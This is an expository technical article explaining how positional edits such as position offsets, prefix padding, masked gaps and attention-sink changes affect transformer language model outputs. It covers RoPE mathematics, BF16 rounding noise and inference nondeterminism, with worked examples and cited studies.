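# How Moving Tokens Without Changing the Text Alters Language Model Behaviour

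## Tokens, positions and the edits that move them

A positional edit changes where tokens sit in a language model's input without changing the words of the task or their order. Examples include putting padding before a prompt, adding a constant to every position number, inserting a hidden gap in the middle of the text, and deleting or duplicating the token at the start. These edits wouldn't matter to a person reading the prompt, but a model computes with the positions and with every token in its input, so its output can change by anything from rounding error to a large amount.

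Many of these edits happen by accident, in software that runs several prompts together or formats a chat. Others are deliberate, as when researchers who study long inputs use them to separate the effect of an input's length from the effect of its content. Such edits also appeal to safety and interpretability researchers because, if an edit changed a model's internal activations but not the text, a change in output would suggest that the activations matter beyond what the text conveys. Whether any positional edit supports that conclusion depends on what it disturbs inside the model.

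### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer, a program that comes with the model, cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Hugging Face, the company that maintains the widely used open-source library Transformers for running models, gives an example in its *Glossary* of a tokenizer that splits "VRAM" into three pieces. The question "Is ice cold?" might become four tokens: "Is", "ice", "cold" and the question mark. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every input, which would bring the count to five.

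The model looks up a vector for each token and then updates that vector layer by layer. The running vector for a token is its residual stream, a name that comes from how the updates work: each component of a layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a^{\ell j} + m^{\ell},$$

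where $a^{\ell j}$ is the contribution of the $j$-th attention head and $m^{\ell}$ that of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out, the model then multiplies the last token's final vector by a matrix that yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. For "Is ice cold?" the first word of the answer therefore comes from the vector at the question mark.

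Attention is the only step at which information passes from one token to another. Each head makes three vectors out of each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update the question mark, the head takes the dot product of the question mark's query with the key of every token it may use. A high product means a good match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. With $q_i$ for the query at place $i$, $k_j$ for the key at place $j$ and $d$ for the length of these vectors, the weight is

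$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. "Ice" can attend to BOS, "Is" and itself, but not to "cold". The question mark can attend to all five tokens.

In this formula, the visible tokens share a fixed total of attention. If the question mark's five scores were equal, each token would get a fifth of the attention. Adding three more visible tokens with the same score would reduce each share to an eighth, even though the words of the question hadn't changed. The number of terms in the denominator also grows along the sequence. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) points out that the weights therefore contain some information about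 absolute position even when the scores do not.

Because the causal mask prevents "cold" from affecting "ice", the vectors for "ice" are final once computed, and the software can store its keys and values in a KV cache for later use. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that when the model predicts token 1,001, it takes the keys and values of the earlier tokens from the cache and computes new ones only for the latest token. The cache does not change the mathematics. With or without it, the earlier text affects a later token only through these keys and values, which depend on how the model processed the earlier tokens as well as on which tokens they were.

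### Two ways of supplying position

The dot product of two vectors does not reflect where the tokens are in the text, so designers supply that information separately. They give each token a position ID, an integer that counts up from zero by default. In "Is ice cold?", BOS has position ID 0, "Is" has 1, "ice" has 2, "cold" has 3 and the question mark has 4. In the Transformers library, the position IDs are an optional argument that the software fills in if the caller omits it. A caller can therefore pass different position IDs without changing the tokens.

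In the older of the two common designs, the model learns one vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. "Ice" at position 2 is represented by the vector for "ice" plus the vector for position 2. GPT-2, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT models work this way. The number of position vectors is fixed, which limits the length of the input. The design doesn't relate the vector for position 102 to the vector for position 2, so a model that treats "ice cold" the same way at both positions has learned to do so from its training data.

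*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other design, rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Ruscio and colleagues describe as the dominant choice in open-source models. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position ID just before the head compares them, rather than adding a position vector to the residual stream. A guide from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, explains why shifting both tokens by the same amount doesn't change the score: the dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them, and the shift rotates both vectors equally.

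How a model encodes position determines where an edit to the position IDs can act. In a model with learned position vectors, the new ID changes the residual stream, and through it the queries, keys, values and all later layers. In a RoPE model, the ID enters only through the comparison of queries with keys. Results from GPT-2, which uses learned vectors, may therefore be weak evidence about Llama or Qwen, which use RoPE.

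### What stands in front of a prompt

Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so nothing else in the prompt affects its vectors at any layer. When that token is always BOS, the model has the same vectors at the start of every input. Later tokens often give the first token a large share of their attention even though it carries no information about the topic. This pattern is called an attention sink, and a later section discusses its origin. Ruscio and colleagues suppressed the sink at the first position by replacing BOS with an uncommon word. Of the models they studied, Llama 3.2 adds BOS automatically but Qwen 2.5 does not, so in Qwen the first token of the running example is "Is".

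In a chat, more tokens come before the user's text. A chat model still continues a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template converts the list of messages into that sequence and adds control tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral-7B base. One template wraps the user's message in a pair of instruction markers, while the other uses a different marker for each speaker's role. The same question therefore has different positions and neighbouring tokens in the two models. If a developer uses a template to produce text and then tokenizes that text with the default settings, the tokenizer may add a second BOS token. Hugging Face warns that such duplicates hurt performance, and a report by the user irvingjr, *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, shows a few lines of code that produce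 one.

Pad tokens come from batching. Hardware runs many prompts at once most easily when they form a rectangular array, so software pads the shorter prompts to the length of the longest. In an example from Hugging Face's *Glossary*, two sentences have 8 and 19 tokens. The software adds eleven pads to the right of the shorter one and passes along an attention mask, a row of ones and zeros in which zero marks a position that no token may attend to. Models that generate text need the pads on the left, because the software reads the prediction off the rightmost token, which must be a real one. Packing avoids pads by joining the prompts end to end, but according to PyTorch's documentation it requires custom attention masks and position IDs, which not all models support.

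Masked pads should have no effect on the answer. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) lists how this goes wrong in practice. If a developer leaves out the attention mask, the model treats the pads as ordinary input. Padding on the right can corrupt generation, and so can using the end-of-sequence token as the pad.

Even with a correct mask, the position IDs must also skip the pads. *Batch generation with GPT2*, a forum post by the developer who added that feature to the Transformers library, describes the earlier fault. With two pads before a three-token prompt, the software numbered the whole row 0 to 4, so the prompt began at position 2 instead of 0. The effect of left padding therefore depends on both the mask and the numbering. If the pads are visible to the model, the prompt has extra tokens in front of it. If the mask hides them but the numbering counts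 them, only the prompt's positions change. If the mask hides them and the numbering skips them, the padding has no effect on the prompt.

### Five edits

A *uniform offset* adds the same number to every position ID and leaves the tokens unchanged. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, call this a phase shift, giving the example of a sentence whose IDs start at 101 instead of 1. In most of their runs, they left the special start token at position 1 and shifted everything else, because the models did markedly better that way. That shift is no longer uniform, since it keeps the distances within the sentence but adds 100 to the distance between the start token and the sentence.

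*Prefix padding* puts tokens without task content before the prompt and lets the model attend to them. Himelstein and colleagues prepended 1 to 128 pad tokens and marked them as valid in the attention mask to imitate common coding errors.

A *masked gap* is a stretch of tokens that take up positions in the sequence but that no other token can attend to. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used masked gaps to lengthen an input without adding distraction. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated their procedure in a simpler form, by deleting the hidden tokens and advancing the position IDs of all later tokens by the number deleted. Liu checked on a Llama model that this matches explicit masking. Liu's retrieval experiments keep the first tokens of the sequence visible so that the gap does not also remove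 the attention sink.

A *sink edit* removes, moves or repeats the first token. Ruscio and colleagues moved the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token to position 8 in one set of runs. In another, they replaced it with an uncommon word from the vocabulary, which is similar to removing it.

*Filler after the question* inserts tokens with no task content, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

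The table applies each edit to "Is ice cold?" in a model that uses BOS. Position IDs follow the default numbering unless the edit sets them. Figures for the four content tokens are listed in the order "Is", "ice", "cold" and the question mark. The number of tokens that a token can attend to includes the token itself.

| Edit | Token list | Position IDs of the content tokens | Distances between content tokens | Tokens each can attend to | First token |
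|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BOS Is ice cold ? | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 between neighbours | 2, 3, 4, 5 | BOS |
| Uniform offset of 100 | unchanged | 101, 102, 103, 104 | unchanged | unchanged | BOS |
| Prefix padding, three pads | pad pad pad BOS Is ice cold ? | 4, 5, 6, 7 | unchanged | 5, 6, 7, 8 | pad |
| Masked gap of three after "ice" | unchanged, apart from hidden tokens | 1, 2, 6, 7 | "ice" to "cold" grows from 1 to 4 | unchanged | BOS |
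| Sink edit: BOS removed | Is ice cold ? | 0, 1, 2, 3 | unchanged | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Is |
| Sink edit: BOS repeated | BOS BOS Is ice cold ? | 2, 3, 4, 5 | unchanged | 3, 4, 5, 6 | BOS |
| Sink edit: BOS moved behind "ice" | Is ice BOS cold ? | 0, 1, 3, 4 | "ice" to "cold" grows from 1 to 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Is |
| Filler after the question, three dots | BOS Is ice cold ? . . . | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged; the last dot has 8 | BOS |

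The uniform offset changes only the position IDs, and filler after the question changes only the sequence that the content tokens belong to. Prefix padding changes four things, so an experimenter who finds an effect cannot tell from that result alone whether it came from the higher position IDs, the extra tokens competing for attention or the pad that replaces BOS at the start. Inserting the pads after BOS keeps the first token the same, though it also moves the content further from BOS. Removing or repeating BOS shifts the content by one position, which explicit position IDs can cancel.

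Filler after the question differs from the other edits because the causal mask prevents it from changing the vectors of any token in the question. Adding three dots instead moves the model's prediction to the last dot, three positions later, and adds three tokens' worth of computation before the answer.

### What "unchanged content" means

From here on, content counts as unchanged if the tokens that carry the task are the same and in the same order. All five edits meet this definition. Only the uniform offset and the masked gap also meet a stricter one, which requires every visible token to be the same.

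Problems arise where the two tests disagree, because a pad token is itself an input. It has a vector and, when unmasked, supplies keys and values to every token after it. Training normally masks pads, as Himelstein and colleagues note, so the model has had little training on unmasked ones. If a developer has reused the end-of-sequence token as the pad, the model is familiar with it, but as a sign that the previous text is over. Sinha and colleagues found that performance improved again when they put an end-of-sequence token in front of their shifted sentences. They attribute this to training, which packs many texts into one long sequence with that token as the boundary between them. Tokens that contain no words can still carry information, including dots and blank space, which have uses in ordinary writing.

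Even the strict test does not account for the distances between tokens, which are also part of the input. The masked gap keeps every visible token the same but can place two neighbouring words thousands of positions apart, and Liu objects that models never encounter such gaps in training. A drop in accuracy is therefore hard to attribute to one cause, because the input can be quite unlike anything the model has learned from even when the text is identical.

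### Reordering is a different experiment

In many studies of position effects, experimenters shuffle the documents in a prompt or the options in a multiple-choice question. This reordering differs from the edits above because it changes which content tokens precede which. Suppose an experimenter swaps the options in "Is ice hot or cold?" In the original, "cold" can attend to "hot"; after the swap, "hot" can attend to "cold" instead. Under a causal mask, this change in preceding content alters both words' vectors at every layer after the first attention step, whatever their position numbers. Moving BOS into the middle of a sentence changes what precedes BOS but keeps the content tokens in the same order.

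The same caution applies to tests of retrieval from long inputs, where earlier work that Liu cites found that success depends on the position of the evidence. Moving a fact from the beginning of a document to the middle changes its position ID and its distance from the question. It also changes which sentences can affect the model's representation of the fact, and which sentences' representations the fact can affect. Liu keeps the evidence in the same place within each comparison and varies only the material around it. A model that is sensitive to the order of answer options may be unaffected by a uniform offset, so results for one do not apply to the other.

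## Changing position numbers under fixed tokens

A uniform offset is the simplest of the five edits. In a RoPE model, it would have no effect if computers did exact arithmetic, but because they round, it can change the output slightly. An experimenter therefore has to check whether the change is larger than the one rounding produces when the position IDs stay the same.

### Why a uniform offset cancels

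RoPE splits each query and each key into pairs of coordinates and treats every pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position $m$, it rotates the point by the angle $m\theta$, which amounts to multiplying it by the matrix

$$R(m) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each pair has its own speed $\theta$. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical choice as $\theta_r = 10{,}000^{-2r/d}$ for pair number $r$, counting from zero, where $d$ is the length of the query. In Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, where $d$ is 128, the first of the 64 pairs turns by one radian per position and the last by about 0.0001 radian.

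To compare a query $q$ at position $m$ with a key $k$ at position $n$, the attention head takes the dot product of the rotated vectors:

$$(R(m)\,q)^\top (R(n)\,k) = q^\top R(m)^\top R(n)\, k.$$

Multiplying the two matrices gives $\cos m\theta \cos n\theta + \sin m\theta \sin n\theta$ in the top left corner, which equals $\cos((n-m)\theta)$. The other three entries simplify in the same way, so

$$R(m)^\top R(n) = R(n-m).$$

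The dot product depends on the two tokens' positions only through the distance between them, $n-m$, so adding 100 to both positions doesn't change it. The attention score is the sum of the dot products for all the coordinate pairs, so it doesn't change either.

The offset therefore leaves the model's output unchanged. A RoPE model adds no position vector to the residual stream, so the vectors that enter the first layer are the same with or without the offset. Equal scores give equal attention weights, and RoPE does not rotate the value vectors that each head sums using those weights. The first layer therefore produces the same output, the second layer starts from the same input, and so on up to the final probabilities. This argument holds only if every token moves by the same offset, including BOS and any tokens whose keys are already in the KV cache.

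### The same calculation with rounding

In an example with a single pair and $\theta = 1$, the query and the key are both $(1, 0)$ before rotation. With the key at position 3 and the query at position 5, the rotated vectors are $(\cos 3, \sin 3)$ and $(\cos 5, \sin 5)$, and their dot product is $\cos 2$, or about −0.41615. At positions 103 and 105, all four coordinates are different, but the dot product is still $\cos 2$.

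Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, it can represent only multiples of 1/256. The step is 1/512 between 0.25 and 0.5, and keeps halving with each smaller range. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the software rotates the queries and keys in 32-bit precision, then rounds them to BF16 before taking the dot product. The values in the lower half of the table are calculated in the same order, with no further rounding after the coordinates are rounded.

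| Key and query positions | Rotated key | Rotated query | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5, exact | (−0.98999, 0.14112) | (0.28366, −0.95892) | −0.41615 |
| 103 and 105, exact | (−0.78223, 0.62299) | (−0.24096, −0.97054) | −0.41615 |
| 3 and 5, coordinates in BF16 | (−0.98828, 0.14160) | (0.28320, −0.95703) | −0.41540 |
| 103 and 105, coordinates in BF16 | (−0.78125, 0.62109) | (−0.24121, −0.96875) | −0.41324 |

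The rounded dot products differ by about 0.002, or half a percent. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains with a formula why the error depends on position. If $h$ is the step between neighbouring BF16 numbers and a value lies a fraction $u$ of the way from one to the next, rounding changes the value by $-hu$ when $u$ is below one half and by $h(1-u)$ when it is above. The key's second coordinate at position 3 lies 0.507 of the way from 144/1024 to 145/1024, so it rounds up by 0.0005. At position 103 it lies 0.485 of the way from 159/256 to 160/256, so it rounds down by 0.0019. An offset changes where every coordinate lies between neighbouring BF16 numbers, so the rounding errors need not match.

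### Learned position vectors

No such cancellation protects a model with learned position vectors. In 2022, when most large models still used them, Sinha and colleagues applied their phase shift to four families of them: RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT. Their first test used BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs a grammatical English sentence with an ungrammatical one. A model passes an item if it has the lower perplexity on the grammatical sentence. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so lower is better.)

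Shifting the position numbers sharply lowered scores in every model family except RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2, did worst. GPT-2 had its lowest perplexity at zero shift for more than 70% of the sentences. If it had learned to treat all starting positions alike, no single shift would have been best for so many sentences.

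The gap between the fixed start token and the shifted sentence probably didn't cause the damage, because the models did even worse when the start token moved too.

On six question-answering and classification tasks, OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters mostly lost accuracy under a shift, especially when the prompt contained no worked examples. But many prompts had their best accuracy at a non-zero starting position, and larger models were no steadier than small ones. Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned models at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 and tested each at all four. Accuracy dropped when the training and test shifts differed, possibly because fine-tuning had tied the task to certain positions. Accuracy was also lower when the two shifts matched at a value other than zero, so some of the weakness must have existed before fine-tuning.

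*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports consistent results from shifting all position IDs in eight pretrained models, some with absolute position vectors and some with RoPE. In the models with absolute position vectors, the shift changed the most likely next token at 14.0% to 87.4% of positions and lowered the log-likelihood of the text by 0.20 to 6.77 nats per token. This means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of between about 1.2 and almost 900.

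### Shifting and stretching

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, compared shifting tokens with scaling them. They treat each token as if it lasted for a length of time, normally one unit, and allow position IDs to be fractions. Shifting moved every token in a sentence later by the same amount, up to 10 positions. Scaling made every token longer or shorter, so the spacing between neighbours was no longer 1.

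Marro and colleagues tested both edits on three short inputs, such as "The capital of France is", in six RoPE models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Shifting had a negligible effect on the predicted next word, while scaling changed it substantially in every model. The derivation above predicts this difference. Doubling the positions in the worked example, from 3 and 5 to 6 and 10, doubles the distance and changes the exact dot product from −0.416 to $\cos 4$, or −0.654. Their method also multiplies each token's attention by its duration, but a factor common to all tokens cancels in the softmax, so the altered distances are the likely cause of the changed predictions.

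They then repeated the shift in GPT-2. Its probabilities changed more than those of the RoPE models, but its top prediction stayed the same for moderate shifts. This effect is milder than the one found in 2022, probably because the methods differed. The shifts were at most 10 positions rather than hundreds, and a disturbance that would reverse a close comparison between two similar sentences can leave the most likely word after "The capital of France is" unchanged.

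### Bfloat16 and the first token

Wang and colleagues asked in 2024 whether the cancellation holds in a real RoPE model that runs in BF16. They passed the same text through LLaMA-2-7B at two offsets, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and compared the attention weights. In the notation of the previous section, where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, their measure for a text of $L$ tokens is

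$$D = \sum_{l,h}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{1}{L-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{L}\left|a^{lh}_{ij}(\Delta_1)-a^{lh}_{ij}(\Delta_2)\right|.$$

For each token $j$, the inner part averages the change in attention over all tokens that can attend to it. The outer sums add these averages over every token, layer $l$ and head $h$.

They held one offset at 16, varied the other from 0 to 2,000, and averaged the results over 50 texts of 4,096 tokens. In BF16, the attention weights changed with the offset. The effect disappeared when they converted the model's weights to 32-bit precision, so rounding was the cause. A model with random weights showed a smaller discrepancy in BF16 than the trained one, so training had amplified it.

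Most of the difference came from attention to the first token, the usual attention sink. Without that token, the remaining tokens kept the relative property. The discrepancy in the first token's raw scores also grew as Wang and colleagues lengthened the text from 64 to 8,192 tokens. They hypothesize that the first token's position ID works somewhat like an absolute position in BF16.

They describe the relative property of RoPE as broken under BF16. That wording is stronger than the measurement supports for a model in use, because $D$ adds up small changes over all of the model's 1,024 heads and does not measure the output. Their other evidence comes from training on several documents packed into one long sequence, masked so that no document could attend to another. They either numbered the whole sequence continuously or restarted the count at each document. The two schemes are mathematically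 equivalent, yet the model trained with restarted numbering consistently scored better on RULER, a benchmark of long-input tasks. This result doesn't imply that an offset makes a finished model less accurate, because small errors can build up over many training updates.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* later measured predictions directly. In its RoPE models, shifting the position numbers in 32-bit precision changed at most 0.038% of the top predictions, and in every such case the two leading tokens were nearly tied. The largest relative change in the attention scores was 0.0032, about the size of the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit runs with no shift. In 64-bit precision, this change fell to less than one part in a hundred billion. An effect of position itself would have stayed the same size as precision increased, so this is strong evidence that rounding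 alone caused the changes.

*Where Rounding Happens Matters* supports the view that rounding in RoPE has larger effects during training. Aligning where rounding happens in the RoPE computation made reinforcement learning more stable, including for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on mathematics problems.

These results don't show how often a large uniform offset changes the top prediction in BF16, because the 2024 study measured attention and the 2026 study measured predictions at higher precision. The rate is probably about the same as for other changes that affect only rounding, which several groups have measured.

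### The noise floor

The noise floor is the change in output caused by rounding and hardware alone, with the input unchanged. It exists because computers round as they add, so the total can depend on the order of the numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a number format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half a step, and the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes first or second, each small number is added to 1 separately, and the total stays at 1 because each is less than half a step. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many threads, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of prompts in the batch.

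The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), the largest relative rounding error is about 0.0039 in BF16 and 0.0005 in FP16, the other common 16-bit format. FP16 has three more binary digits of precision than BF16, and the 32-bit format, FP32, has 13 more than FP16.

Researchers usually measure the noise under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so that random sampling plays no part. Yuan and colleagues ran each problem in 12 settings that combined two GPU models, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared single prompts with batches. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched between two libraries that compute attention, FlashAttention and FlashInfer.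 Verma also turned prefix caching on and off, a feature that reuses the stored keys and values when several prompts begin alike. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on one GPU. (They are not the group that studied masked gaps.)

| What differed between runs | Source | What changed in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 1 or 32, BF16 | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | 1.0% of next tokens |
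| Batch of 1 or 32, FP16 | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | 0.1% of next tokens |
| Batch of 1 or 32, FP32 | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | no next tokens |
| Attention in separate steps or fused into one, BF16 | *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* | the next token on 8.0% of prompts |
| Attention library | Verma | the text on 39% to 55% of prompts |
| Prefix caching on or off | Verma | the text on 30% to 52% of prompts |
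| GPU model, GPU count and batch size, BF16 | Yuan and colleagues | the text on over 90% of problems |
| GPU model, GPU count and batch size, FP32 | Yuan and colleagues | the text on 2.2% of problems |
| BF16 or FP16 | Du and colleagues | the text on 49% to 100% of prompts |

The percentages for single tokens can't be compared with those for whole texts, because a long text has many chances to change. The rows also come from different models and tasks. Even so, in most of the 16-bit comparisons, changes outside the input altered a third or more of the generated texts. Prefix caching is a striking example because storing keys and values doesn't alter the mathematics.

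An experimenter could easily miss this noise. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every prompt twice under identical conditions and found no changed tokens, and Du and colleagues also got identical repeats within each format. Verma found that under 1% of texts differed when the attention library stayed the same. Suppose someone reruns a prompt, gets the same answer, then adds an offset and gets a different one. The difference could come from rounding alone, because the rerun repeated the same rounding errors and the offset replaced them with new ones. A fair comparison needs a second change that also affects only rounding, such as a different batch size.

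The noise can also disappear at certain batch sizes and text lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested one small Qwen model in BF16 with texts of 384 tokens. Running a text in a batch of 16 instead of alone changed the gap between the two highest scores at 54% of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect. They attribute this to how the software chooses an order of addition for each array shape. A uniform offset keeps the shape the same, but adding tokens changes it and may introduce or remove the noise.

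The code used for an experiment can add noise. Fused attention does not store the full matrix of attention weights, so researchers who want to inspect them may have to use a slower implementation that computes attention in separate steps. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* found that the two implementations agree in FP32 but not in BF16.

### How a last-bit difference changes a text

Rounding errors usually leave the top token in place. Suppose token $a$ leads token $b$ with scores $z_a$ and $z_b$, and a different rounding path changes those scores by $e_a$ and $e_b$. Then $b$ overtakes $a$ exactly when

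$$e_b - e_a > z_a - z_b.$$

The outcome therefore depends on the lead as well as the error. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Du and colleagues found that switching format typically changes a score by about 0.026. Where the BF16 and FP16 texts first diverged, the median lead was only 0.00001. About half of these cases were exact ties in BF16, whose coarse steps can give two tokens the same score. In comparable prompts whose texts agreed, the median lead was 5.9. The evidence from batches is similar. In one FP16 run by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 changed tokens came from the 4.3% of steps with a lead below 0.05.

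Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a flip. In one run, the model assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first text continued with "know" and the second with "have". Because each later token depends on the ones before it, the texts can then diverge further even if no other rounding error matters. In Du and colleagues' tests, the first difference typically came after 34 to 50 tokens, except in the Qwen models. The diverging TinyLlama texts differed in length by 34 tokens on average.

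Rare flips are enough to change most long texts. If each token had an independent 1% chance of flipping, 63% of texts would contain a flip within 100 tokens. This is only a rough guide because real flips cluster at uncertain steps, but it shows how a small flip rate per token is consistent with the large percentages for whole texts.

A changed transcript is therefore weak evidence that an offset had any effect beyond rounding, or that the answer changed. Du and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For 97.6% of the problems, the programs it generated in BF16 and FP16 had the same outcome when run, although their text matched for only 26.2%.

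Average scores can also mislead by staying nearly the same when individual answers change. On grade-school mathematics, the same model's accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other, yet its answers to 19% of the problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When Verma turned on prefix caching for another Qwen model, 47% of the texts changed and 1.5% of the answers went from right to wrong, but average accuracy stayed almost the same. Long chains of reasoning can be even less stable. Yuan and colleagues found that one DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings.

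A better test of an offset compares the model's probabilities on one fixed text, so that an early flip can't change the input to later steps. Repeating the comparison in FP32 helps separate the two explanations. If the difference shrinks towards zero, rounding caused it, but if it stays the same size, the edit changed something the model computes with, such as the distance between two tokens.

### Uneven changes

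Moving some position IDs but not others changes the distances between them, so the model's output can change even with exact arithmetic. A masked gap changes these distances in a regular way. In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, Han and Ji (2025) changed them irregularly by adding random offsets to the position IDs of some of the keys inside the attention layers of Llama 3.2 models.

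Changing the keys' position numbers did little harm to the models' performance on average. On a collection of scientific papers, perplexity was 3.688 without any edits. Moving 1% of the keys by up to 10 positions in either direction raised it by 0.01, and moving 10% raised it only slightly.

Han and Ji then measured accuracy on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, with offsets of up to 5 positions. For comparison, they also moved words in the text over the same range. This is a different experiment because it reorders the text, but it gives a sense of scale.

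| Share affected | Accuracy with random position offsets | Accuracy with words moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.53 | 42.53 |
| 0.1% | 42.64 | 42.53 |
| 1% | 42.74 | 42.37 |
| 5% | 42.42 | 42.34 |
| 10% | 42.44 | 41.44 |
| 50% | 37.19 | 37.39 |

Up to 10%, accuracy with random offsets stays within about 0.2 points of the original and sometimes exceeds it, which looks like chance variation. At 50%, accuracy drops by more than 5 points.

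Han and Ji explain the tolerance by the form attention scores take after training. They found that a score is close to the sum of two terms, one that depends on the query and the distance and one that depends on the query and the key. This approximation correlated with the real scores at 0.959. A wrong distance therefore disturbs the first term but has little effect on the match between query and key.

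The sum arises because a few slowly rotating pairs of coordinates have much larger values than the rest and dominate the score. At the speeds given above for LLaMA-2-7B, an error of 10 positions turns the slowest pair by about 0.001 radian. The fastest pair is far more sensitive, and moving the key in the worked example from position 3 to position 4 changes the dot product from −0.416 to 0.540. In a trained model, however, fast pairs contribute comparatively little to the score.

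Random and uniform offsets can thus look equally harmless on a benchmark for unrelated reasons. A uniform offset leaves the exact scores unchanged. Random offsets change them, and the change would remain in FP32, but it is usually too small to affect the average result. Averages also don't measure how many individual answers changed. In the comparison of number formats, nearly a fifth of the answers could change while accuracy moved by a single point.

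## The start of the sequence: the causal mask and attention sinks

Adding the same offset to every token's position in a RoPE model leaves attention unchanged apart from rounding. Putting visible tokens in front of a prompt also moves it to later positions, but those tokens receive some of the attention, and one of them becomes the first token of the sequence, which has a special role in most language models.

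### Extra tokens dilute attention

Suppose a head gives the attention sink a score of 5 and four other tokens a score of 0. The softmax works with the exponentials of the scores, about 148.4 for $e^5$ and 1 for $e^0$, so the sink's weight is

$$\frac{148.4}{148.4 + 4} = 0.974.$$

With 100 more visible tokens that also score 0, it falls to

$$\frac{148.4}{148.4 + 104} = 0.588.$$

The original scores haven't changed, but the sink's share of attention has dropped from 97% to 59%, the four original tokens' combined share has dropped from 2.6% to 1.6%, and the new tokens receive almost 40%. A uniform offset can't cause this shift, because it leaves the same five terms in the softmax sum.

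The original tokens lose only one percentage point of attention, but the head's output can change more than that suggests. A sink often has a short value vector, so attention to it adds little to the output. Before the edit, the head in the example outputs very little. After the edit, two fifths of its attention goes to the new tokens, whose value vectors may not be short.

To get back to 97%, the sink's score would have to rise by the logarithm of 104/4, or about 3.3. The rise needed grows slowly with length, so a head whose sink has a big enough lead can keep that sink in long texts. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that the heads with the strongest focus on BOS in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models kept it as the context grew. The toy case therefore exaggerates the dilution for these heads, and is probably a better guide to heads with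 a moderate sink.

### Traces of absolute position

The same sum gives attention weights a trace of absolute position. If every score depends only on distance, so that a query at position $i$ gives a key at position $j$ the score $f(i-j)$, then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{e^{f(0)} + e^{f(1)} + \dots + e^{f(i)}}.$$

For a given distance, the numerator of the attention weight is always the same, but the denominator has $i+1$ terms for a token at position $i$. If all scores are equal, a token at position 1 gives its predecessor half of its attention, while a token at position 100 gives its predecessor 1/101. If scores fall off quickly with distance, the sum in the denominator soon levels off, and the weight depends less and less on the token's position.

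Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position leaks into attention in this and other ways. For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia passages and fitted two regressions. The baseline has a separate free parameter for every distance, so it captures everything that distance alone can explain. The full model adds the positions of the query and the key. Their measure of leakage is the gain in explained variance:

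$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}.$$

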